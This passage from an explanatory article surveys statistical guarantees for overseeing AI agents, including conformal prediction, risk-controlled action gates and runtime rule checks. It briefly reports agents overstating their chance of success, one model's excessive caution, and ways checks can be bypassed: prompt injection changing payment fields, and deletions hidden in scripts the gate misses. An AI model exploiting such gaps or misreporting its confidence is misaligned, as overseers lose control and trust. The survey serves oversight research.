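| Change an address | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.03 | Run | Run |
| Merge two customer records | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.42 | Hold | Hold |
| Repair a corrupted table | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.03 | Run | Hold |

The agent repairs corrupted tables nearly as well as any policy could, but it still fails about 40% of the time. An overseer who cares about failures should therefore base the gate on the lower end of the return certificate. The optimality certificate is more useful for deciding whether to train the system further. More training could help with merging records, but it can add at most 3 percentage points to the success rate on corrupted tables.

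If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the limit on failures is 1%, and none of the three tasks passes. The lower end of the return certificate would have to be at least 0.99. If the overseer wants the two risks together to stay within 1%, it would have to be at least 0.995, with δ = 0.5%. Because the upper end can't exceed 1, a certificate with a lower end of at least 0.99 is no wider than 0.01. In the example with 100 states, ORLC's formula allows about 11 billion episodes with certificates wider than that.

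False alarms are a burden too. If 42% of alarms are real, calling a person at every alarm is worthwhile when the harm from a bad episode is more than about 2.4 times the burden of a call (1/0.42), assuming the person handles the task well.

A gate that holds back episodes with wide certificates can stay closed, because it also holds back the data that would narrow the certificates. ORLC prefers actions with high optimistic values, so a wide certificate often means that it is about to try something it knows little about. The system can learn from watching a human do the task, but only about the actions that the human chooses. The limit on the number of large certificates assumes that the algorithm runs its own policy every time, so it no longer applies when episodes are held back. An overseer could let the system explore in a simulator, or only on changes that the company can reverse.

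### Answering or declining to answer

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had earlier proposed KWIK, a framework that amounts to a yes-or-no certificate. For each input, the learner must output either a prediction within ε of the truth or "I don't know". If it declines, it observes the answer, possibly with noise. A single prediction off by more than ε makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The framework also limits how often the learner may decline.

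The opening example in "Knows What It Knows" has three routes across a small network. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The learner first takes the middle route, and its total cost is 13. Ordinary regression on that data estimates a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so a learner that relies on those estimates will always take the middle route. A KWIK learner instead identifies which costs it can deduce from its data. It can deduce that the bottom route is worse than the middle one, but it can't deduce the cost of one link on the top route. It therefore tries the top route and finds a total cost of 12.

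A KWIK learner, which declines to predict when it would otherwise have to guess, may decline many times. To estimate a single unknown probability to within ε, it may decline ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times, which is about 18,400 for an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence. For some problems the number of refusals grows exponentially. Suppose an action is safe only if every condition on a hidden list holds, and the list draws on 40 yes-or-no variables. A learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to decline on the order of a million times. Li and colleagues also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and leave the case where it isn't as an open problem.

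In KWIK, someone has to fix the accuracy ε before learning starts. A policy certificate is a number, so the overseer can choose the tolerance later and make it stricter for irreversible tasks.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn the estimate into a lower bound on the new policy's expected return before anyone runs it. They multiply each recorded episode's return by a weight. To get the weight, they divide the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability at each step, then multiply these ratios together. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the old one count for more, so the average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's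 expected return.

But the weights can be enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. In a test on a simulated car climbing a hill, the weighted returns of 100,000 episodes averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the true average was known to be between 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted returns at a threshold, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average, which was 0.154 in this test, is also a lower bound on the true average.

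They then used a simulator built from a large company's data to work through a decision about whether to deploy a new web advertising policy. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode of 20 advertisements. After 2 million recorded episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, an improvement but perhaps too small to justify the cost of switching. After they collected 3 million more episodes with the old policy, the bound rose to 0.0803, and they deployed the new policy in the simulator, where its true value was about 0.086.

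This method needs no model of the environment, so the number of states doesn't matter. It requires an old policy that chose its actions at random with known probabilities. If the old policy never took some action that the new one favours, the estimate errs on the low side, which is the safe direction. The new policy also has to be fixed independently of the data used to evaluate it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a later algorithm that also proposes the policy. The user picks a performance floor and a δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most δ. Both bounds concern an average over all future users, so they suit a decision about a wider rollout better than a decision about one episode.

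For language models, the weights become much more extreme. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each token (word piece) in a 1,000-token response, the weight is about 21,000. *OTROPE* (2026) reports that such weights are hard to estimate and highly unstable for long responses, and proposes a method that avoids them. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also avoids them, by training a model of the environment on the logs and simulating the new agent inside it, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used pilot logs from a real service, but it capped the weights at 50, evaluated one turn at a time, and did not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

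### Bad outcomes and large problems

A certificate bounds expected return, which is an average over chance events. A policy that always earns 0.95 and one that earns 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest have the same expected return, so the same certificate is valid for both. An overseer who can't accept a rare disaster needs a bound on the bad cases themselves.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the average with a measure based only on the worst share of possible next outcomes at each step. Its algorithm computes a limit on the gap between its policy and the best possible policy under this measure, and stops learning once the limit is at most ε. But the best possible policy may itself be dangerous. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the policy to meet a safety constraint in every episode, in environments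 with a linear structure. This is closer to what an overseer wants, but the constraint again applies to an expected total.

A guarantee can also bound the actual result of a single future episode. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this for a fixed policy facing a new task drawn at random from the same unknown distribution as the test tasks, and mostly argues against it. Such a bound can use only one test run per task, so 50 runs on each of 100 tasks count as 100 data points instead of 5,000. The paper also points out that a warehouse robot may slip occasionally without much harm as long as its long-run output is good. This argument is reasonable for the robot, but not for an agent that might delete a customer table.

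The size of the problem is a more basic obstacle. Steier's example is balancing a pole on a moving cart, a beginner's exercise that takes four numbers to describe. Dividing each number into 10 ranges gives 10,000 states. With 2 actions and 100 steps, the standard formula for finite problems, SAH³/ε², gives about 200 million episodes to get within a tenth of the maximum reward. Linear models need far less data, but only if the problem is linear in the chosen features. Guarantees for more flexible models often assume *Bellman completeness*, which roughly means that the model can represent every result of the backward calculation exactly. Steier says this is rarely possible to check in practice.

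### Language-model agents

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a policy certificate for a language-model agent, or for any system in commercial use. ORLC depends on returning to the same states many times, which an agent working through emails and code almost never does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that each step of such an agent depends on everything before it, which violates the independence assumption that PAC bounds need.

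An overseer could instead ask the agent for its chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three coding models, all since superseded, on 100 software tasks. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. The models' advance estimates also poorly distinguished successes from failures. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher estimate between 53% and 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

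The overconfidence is easy to correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment to estimates made after the work reduced the average mismatch between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order, so they separate successes from failures no better than before. A model that succeeds 35% of the time and always answers "35%" is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help an overseer decide which tasks to allow. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models decide more or less rationally whether to attempt a costly task, given their confidence, so their bad decisions come mainly from bad estimates.

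Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model output a confidence c at every step and rewarded it with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. In a simulated household, the average mismatch fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For a go/no-go decision before an episode, recognising the task is the more useful skill. These are still estimates without a proven error rate, and the evidence comes from text games and a simulated shop.

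Some methods add a proven error rate to such predictions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) aimed for correct coverage of whole multi-step runs at least 90% of the time. It reached that target in 11 of 12 test configurations and narrowly missed it in the other, but users must recalibrate for each new environment. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trains a gate that stops an agent's episode early if it looks likely to fail. The gate may also stop episodes that would have succeeded. An optional final test freezes the gate, runs it on fresh episodes, and computes a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the share of successful episodes that it lets through. To show that this share is at least 95%, the test needs at least 59 successful episodes, none of them stopped, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The result can justify switching the gate on, but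 it is only an average over episodes.

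## What does a conformal prediction set promise about the next case?

Conformal prediction turns a model's guesses into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and other researchers developed it from the late 1990s. The method works with any model, including a language model, because it doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its guesses. It needs past cases with known answers, and those cases have to resemble the new one.

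Suppose that before each change to the company's database, a model estimates the probabilities of three outcomes: the change works, it alters the wrong rows, or it deletes data that the company needs. The estimates may be poor. *Split conformal prediction*, the most widely used version, corrects for this in four steps, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

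1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when outcome y fits case x badly. Here it is 1 minus the model's estimated probability of y.
2. Take n past changes that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of what actually happened in each. These are the calibration scores.
3. Choose an error level α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
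4. For a new change x, put every outcome with s(x, y) ≤ q into the set.

With 99 past changes and an error level of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every outcome with an estimated probability of at least 0.15. A change with estimates of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the set {works}, while one with estimates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets {works, alters the wrong rows}. A cautious overseer could allow a change only when "works" is the only outcome in its set.

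### The rank argument

The proof that the set contains the true outcome 90% of the time assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the 100 changes (99 old and one new) would not alter their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they aren't independent.

Leaving ties aside, exchangeability makes the new change's score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it doesn't exceed the 90th smallest and the set contains the true outcome. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses. Therefore

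P(the set contains the true outcome) = 90/100 = 90%.

Ties can only raise this probability.

The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but accuracy does affect the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random collection of answers, just large enough to include the correct one 90% of the time.

The number of past cases limits how low the error level can go. With 99 cases and an error level of 1%, q is the largest of the 99 scores. For any lower error level, the position of q falls beyond the end of the list, so every set must contain every outcome. An error level of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 cases.

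Exchangeability fails if the agent receives an update or the mix of changes shifts. Adaptive conformal inference does not need exchangeability because it adjusts the error level as results come in, but it controls only the long-run error rate.

### What the 90% is an average over

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the new case and the calibration sample. An overseer usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of changes, so an unlucky calibration sample affects all of them.

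Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the exact distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration sample, assuming independent cases and no ties. With 99 cases and an error level of 10% it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 101) ≈ 3 percentage points.

About 46% of calibration samples give a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean coverage across calibration samples. The lower tail of the distribution determines how often an overseer draws a sample with low coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

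An overseer can guard against a bad sample by using a stricter threshold, though this makes the prediction sets larger. Taking the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th gives a true coverage of at least 90% with about 97% confidence.

Averaging over new cases is a harder problem. The 90% is about a case drawn at random, so, like the agent's 0.5% failure rate, it no longer applies once the overseer sees that the next change is a deletion. A conformal set is therefore only partly a prospective guarantee, even though the set itself is about the case at hand.

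### Marginal and conditional coverage

*Marginal coverage* is the average that the rank argument delivers. *Conditional coverage* is the probability that the set contains the truth given what the overseer knows about the case. For the database agent, 98% of changes are reversible and 2% are not. If the sets contain the truth for 91.8% of the reversible changes and for none of the irreversible ones, the marginal coverage is

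0.98 × 0.918 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.90.

The guarantee can hold even when every prediction set for an irreversible change is wrong. If all of those sets are {works}, the cautious overseer allows all of those changes.

This case is extreme, but the errors tend to fall in this direction. Angelopoulos and Bates say that the simple score used here tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. The predictor may well misunderstand deletion just as the agent does.

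*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the distribution. The result applies when exact cases never repeat, as is usual for language-model agents. Any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every case under every distribution must include each possible answer with at least 90% probability. A method that ignored the data and output all possible answers 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

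The proof compares two worlds for any case x and any answer y, however absurd. The second world is the same as the first, except that each case has a tiny probability ε of being exactly x with answer y. In the second world x always has the answer y, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But the 99 calibration cases differ between the two worlds with a probability of at most 99ε, which is about 0.01% if ε is one in a million. Because the calibration cases are almost always the same, the method must include y almost as often in the first world. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must include y at least 90% of the time in the first world too.

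A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 2% of cases. An overseer can get this by requiring marginal coverage of 1 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 99.8%, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 10% of it. But the prediction sets would be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, no method does substantially better than this one.

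### Calibrating each group separately

The impossibility results concern guarantees for all cases or all subgroups at once. An overseer who names a few groups in advance can get a guarantee for each by running the same four steps separately within it, because the rank argument then applies within each group.

Finding enough data is difficult. A record of 1,000 changes contains only 20 irreversible ones. At an error level of 10%, the threshold for that group is the 19th smallest of the 20 scores, and the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. An error level of 1% requires at least 99 irreversible changes, or about 4,950 changes in total.

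Another option is to calibrate separately for each true outcome. When a change is going to alter the wrong rows, the set then includes that outcome at least 90% of the time. This is closer to what an overseer wants, because it limits how many harmful changes go unnoticed. But it needs past examples of harm, and at an error level of 10%, each outcome needs at least nine. Collecting enough failures takes longer when the agent fails less often. The database agent has failed five times in 1,000 changes, so even if the overseer treats all failures as one outcome, "fails" has to go into every set and the cautious overseer can't allow any changes.

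### Roles within a tool call

A single tool call can contain both harmless and dangerous parts. An agent that pays an invoice fills in an amount and an account number. The amount can properly come from an email, but if hidden text in that email changes the account number, the money goes to an attacker. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of a tool call into roles such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content, and calibrates a separate threshold for each role.

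Their score measures how much more a field resembles the untrusted text than the user's own request. The system lets a field through if its score is at or below a threshold. They set each threshold by conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits an expected loss instead of the chance of missing the true answer. The loss is 1 if untrusted text has changed the field against the user's wishes and the system lets it through.

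An overall limit gives weak protection to a rare role. If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in this study, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields.

The researchers tested this on recorded runs from six language models under attack, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, violations got through in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields with an overall limit of 10%, and in none when the limit was calibrated by role. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, GPT-4o-mini's overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within the 10% limit, but every attacked target field got through.

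These comparisons exaggerate the benefit, because the overall limit was 10% while the limit for target fields was 1%. In a fairer test, every method used a 1% limit on target fields. Methods with a single threshold either exceeded that limit, with violations as high as 21.2%, or completed as few as 0.4% of tasks with one of the models. Calibrating by role kept violations between 0% and 0.3% and completed 9% to 15% of tasks.

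Calibration by role still greatly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. With the score that a company could use in practice, agents completed 35.1% of tasks with no defence and 9.9% with calibration by role, if the system rejected every call it flagged. Calibration by role also interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. With a simpler fixed threshold, agents completed 27.2% of tasks, but attacks got through in 2.1% of the attacked runs, compared with none for calibration by role. These results come from replays of old runs, so an agent had no chance to try another approach after a block.

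Some roles were again too rare to calibrate separately. Each calibration sample contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, too few to support a 1% limit, so the researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee covers the pool as a whole but not credentials on their own.

An average can also hide failures within a role. In these tests, attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they had tampered with only one in 1,000, a system that let every attack through would have a violation rate of 0.1% and pass a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

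### What people do with a prediction set

Many overseers will read the set and use their own judgment. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing a conformal set improves people's decisions, in a randomised trial with 450 people in its main experiment. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three.

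People given conformal sets were moderately more accurate on all three tasks than people given the model's top three answers. On the emotions task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they did not consistently make people faster. On two of the three tasks, including emotions, the model's top answer was right more often than the people it was helping. It scored 67.2% on emotions, so an overseer who only wanted accuracy would have done better to use the model's answer alone.

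*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from a trial of 600 people. Participants chose among 1,000 possible labels for each image. On ordinary images, conformal sets were no better than the model's top answer or its top ten answers, and sometimes worse. One likely reason for the difference between the trials is that these top-one and top-ten displays showed the model's confidence in each answer, while the top-three lists in the other trial did not.

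The sets did help with images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost. For the hardest of these, the top ten answers included the right one for only 20% of the images, while the conformal sets included it for 90%. But those sets contained 91 labels on average. Corrupting the images also broke exchangeability, so the good coverage was observed rather than guaranteed.

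Calibrating separately for each group can make human decisions less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 600 people in total. In one, participants guessed people's occupations from photographs. Compared with no help, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for younger people's photographs and 8% for older people's. Sets with equal coverage for each age group raised the odds by 37% for the younger group and lowered them by 9% for the older one. Not all of these estimates were statistically significant, but equal coverage widened the gap between groups in all three experiments.

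Set size probably explains this. The older group was harder for the model, so reaching 90% coverage there took larger sets, and larger sets helped people less. The same could happen with irreversible database changes. Calibrating them separately would correct the coverage, but a reviewer might face a long list of possible outcomes for the changes where a mistake is worst. This matters less if the overseer follows a fixed rule of refusing any change whose set contains a harmful outcome, in which case larger sets lead to more refusals.

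### When a fixed rule is optimal

That fixed rule is the best one for an agent who wants a minimum payoff that holds with probability 1 − α. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that such an agent should choose the action with the best worst-case payoff over the outcomes in the set, and that suitably designed sets contain all the information the agent needs. With the payoffs used earlier, if the set is {works}, the worst result of allowing the change is a gain of 1, so the overseer should allow it. If the set contains a harmful outcome, the worst result is a loss of 99, so the overseer should refuse.

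This kind of caution doesn't account for the size of the losses in the remaining 10% of cases, so the rule would be the same if a harmful change lost 9,999.

The break-even rule needs the probability of failure, which a prediction set doesn't provide. Someone who sees the set {works, alters the wrong rows} can't tell whether the probability of failure is 2% or 60%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is therefore not well defined, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly in a decision rule. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) makes the problem well defined by assuming the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee.

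Suppose the fixed rule allows half of the database agent's changes. A harmful change gets through only if its prediction set misses the truth, which happens for at most 10% of all changes. In the worst case, all of those misses are among the allowed changes, so up to 20% of the allowed changes could be harmful. In general, the limit is α divided by the share of changes allowed. To keep harm within 1% of the allowed changes, the error level would have to be 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration cases. Keeping the same limit for irreversible changes alone would take 199 irreversible cases, which would require a record of about 10,000 changes.

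## Can a single action be released or held back with a guarantee?

An overseer who already knows which actions are unacceptable can write rules to block them without any calibration data. Kaptein and colleagues, who proposed scoring each step by its probability of a violation, describe two ways to apply such rules. In *prospective mode*, software checks every action an agent proposes against the rules, then lets it run, pauses it or blocks it. In *retrospective mode*, the software reads the logs afterwards, so it can raise an alarm but can't prevent the actions it finds there. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as a fallback for companies that can't intercept actions, for instance because an outside supplier runs the agent and shares only its logs.

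The fallback is too weak for irreversible actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight, and concludes that irreversible actions call for real-time intervention, such as a confirmation prompt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use and intervene when necessary, and even a careful later review can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

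*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds a practical reason why someone has to judge an agent's behaviour while it runs. People who review only an agent's outputs don't reliably catch its errors, and testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance. But Kaptein and colleagues remark that sending every action to a human for approval would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. The Spanish data protection authority recommends a narrower rule, that an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people.

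### What rules can and cannot express

The simplest rules need to know only which agent is running. Others depend on what it has done so far, or on what other agents have done. These examples are from Kaptein and colleagues:

| Rule | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|
| The agent must match its registered version | The agent's current definition |
| A high-risk agent needs human approval before any external action | The agent, its earlier steps and the proposed action |
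| Sending data outside scores higher if the agent has read sensitive data | The earlier steps and the proposed action |
| An agent that has seen one side of an information barrier may not touch the other | All of this, plus a record shared by all the company's agents |

Ordinary access permissions usually can't express the last three rules, because such permissions don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An instruction in the agent's prompt can describe any of these rules, but it doesn't stop an agent that ignores it.

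A yes-or-no rule gives a firm but narrow guarantee. "No deletion without approval" ensures that somebody approved each deletion the software intercepted, but not that the deletion was correct. No rule can list every way to alter the wrong rows. The software can also miss a deletion inside a script that the agent writes and runs as a single step, or one made by code that calls the database directly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend confining agents that can run code to an environment where every call passes through the check. They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules, an assumption they considered reasonable in March 2026 but fragile.

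Some rules return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The software combines the scores π₁, π₂, … into

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…,

which is the probability of at least one violation if the scores are accurate and the violations independent. Twenty rules that each return 5% give a combined score of 64%, so a company that keeps adding sensible rules may end up blocking most useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest running new rules in a logging-only mode first. The scores in their own implementation are severity ratings, because nobody has enough labelled runs to turn them into real probabilities. An overseer can't compare a severity rating of 0.02 with a 1% limit on failures.

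### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal risk control gives such a score a statistical meaning without requiring it to be accurate. Suppose a model gives every proposed action a risk score s, and the action runs only if s is at or below a threshold τ. For each of n past cases, let the loss Lᵢ(τ) be 1 if the action was harmful and the threshold would have let it run, and 0 otherwise. The overseer chooses an acceptable level α and takes the largest τ for which

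(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 past cases and α = 1%, the overseer can raise the threshold as long as it would have let through a harmful action in at most nine of those cases.

The proof resembles the rank argument for split conformal prediction and also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable. An overseer who also knew the next case's loss could choose the largest threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The real overseer doesn't know the next loss and uses the worst possible value, which is the extra 1 in the formula. The real threshold is therefore at least as strict, and because a stricter threshold never raises the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

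The last step fails if tightening the threshold can raise the loss. Suppose a threshold lets ten actions run and one is harmful, a rate of 10%. A stricter threshold might hold back five harmless actions and still let the harmful one run, which raises the rate to 20%. So the standard method controls the share of all *proposed* actions that are both harmful and executed, but it can't directly control the share of *executed* actions that are harmful, which can be much larger. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of those are wrong. The error rate is 2% of all queries but 20% of accepted answers, and an overseer deciding whether to trust an accepted answer needs the second figure.

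With a 1% limit, conformal risk control would hold back none of the database agent's changes. Even if the threshold lets all 1,000 run, including the five that failed, the formula gives (5 + 1)/1,001, or about 0.6%. But if the overseer calibrates on only the 20 irreversible changes, the formula can't go below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so no threshold meets the limit and the overseer has to block every irreversible change.

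### Agents that operate a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that use a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Its Guardian model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the screen, the recent history and the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, another model recommends asking the user to confirm, letting the agent reconsider, or aborting. The system also freezes the user's original request and treats any text on the screen as untrusted evidence, which makes it harder for a malicious pop-up to redirect the agent.

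Feng and colleagues say that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average. But their formula divides by all proposed actions, so the rate among executed actions can exceed 1%.

Feng and colleagues built a test called Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, slightly worse than the 3.58% of AutoGLM, a phone agent with no guard. CORA did much better than AutoGLM on intervention score, which balances missed harms against false alarms (85.3% versus 39.6%), and on goal achievement rate (79.8% versus 44.4%). GPT-5 had a harm rate of only 0.4%, but its goal achievement rate was 37.5%, which they attribute to excessive caution or stopping too early. Hand-written triggers did worst, with a harm rate of 24.4%.

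The guarantee doesn't strictly cover these results, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data. On a held-out pool of 1,075 cases, the calibrated threshold stayed well within a 5% budget. CORA's over-intervention rate was 0.4% on harmless tasks but 19.2% on harmful ones.

### The selection problem

An overseer can use a threshold to decide which of an agent's actions to hold back, but may also want to choose between whole policies. Suppose 100 candidate policies each cause harm in 2% of episodes, and the overseer tests each one on 100 episodes. About 13 of them will show no harm, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 13%. Even though every test was fair, an overseer who picks a policy because of its perfect record will underestimate its risk.

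Testing the chosen policy again on fresh data would remove the bias. In a dangerous setting, though, that means running a policy nobody yet knows to be safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this by using only data from earlier policies, beginning with one already known to be safe. Their method makes the choice of policy part of the calibration:

1. Start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and a record of its actions and losses.
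2. Train a new policy π by any method. For each action a, the likelihood ratio π(a)/π₀(a) measures how much more often the new policy takes it.
3. Choose a cap β and define a mixed policy that takes each action with probability proportional to min(π(a), β·π₀(a)).
4. Begin with a very small β, which gives back the safe policy, and raise it gradually. At each value, reweight the recorded losses to estimate the mixed policy's loss, and add an allowance for the worst possible result on the next action.
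5. Stop before the estimate first exceeds α, and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the safe policy deletes a record in 1% of situations and the new policy does so in 20%, a ratio of 20. With β = 2, the weight on deletion is min(0.20, 2 × 0.01) = 0.02, and the weight on everything else is min(0.80, 2 × 0.99) = 0.80. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives a deletion rate of about 2.4%. The search for β works upwards from the safe end and stops at the first failure, so it can't skip a bad value and accept a higher one that passes by luck.

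An agent with a huge number of possible actions can't compute that sum, so it uses *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability min(1, β·π₀(a)/π(a)). Otherwise it discards the action without running it and draws again. In the example, it keeps one in ten proposed deletions and all other proposed actions, which again gives 2.4%. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy wastes fewer draws.

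The resulting bound on expected loss is slightly above α:

α + max(α, B − α)·ε.

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 1%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is about 3%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

In one of three main experiments, they tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise as the threshold tightens. The method filtered medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, by dropping claims with low confidence. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share of false claims among those it kept stayed at or below every target tested. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

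Another experiment used the policy method to choose training examples from three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The method held the rate of forbidden choices to its 20% limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than it did without a limit.

The last experiment had a small language model propose sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

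Limits of 20% and 60% are far above 1%, and an infeasible sequence wastes one evaluation rather than destroying a customer table. Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee is an average over situations and calibration samples. They consider it natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

### Checking results as they arrive

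The methods described so far calibrate on a batch of past cases. Many overseers would rather watch the results come in and allow the system to do more as the evidence builds. An ordinary statistical test doesn't permit this, because it fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who checks every day and stops when the results look good will approve bad systems more often than the stated error rate implies.

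An *e-process* solves this by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose the overseer wants to show that a system's failure rate is below α. A sceptic believes the rate is α or higher and offers bets at odds that would be fair if it were exactly α. The overseer starts with a capital of 1 and stakes an amount set by λ. Each success multiplies the capital by 1 + λα, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α). If the true failure rate is p, the average multiplier is

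1 + λ(α − p).

When the sceptic is right, this is at most 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then says that the probability of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the overseer can check after every result and declare the failure rate below α as soon as the capital reaches 20.

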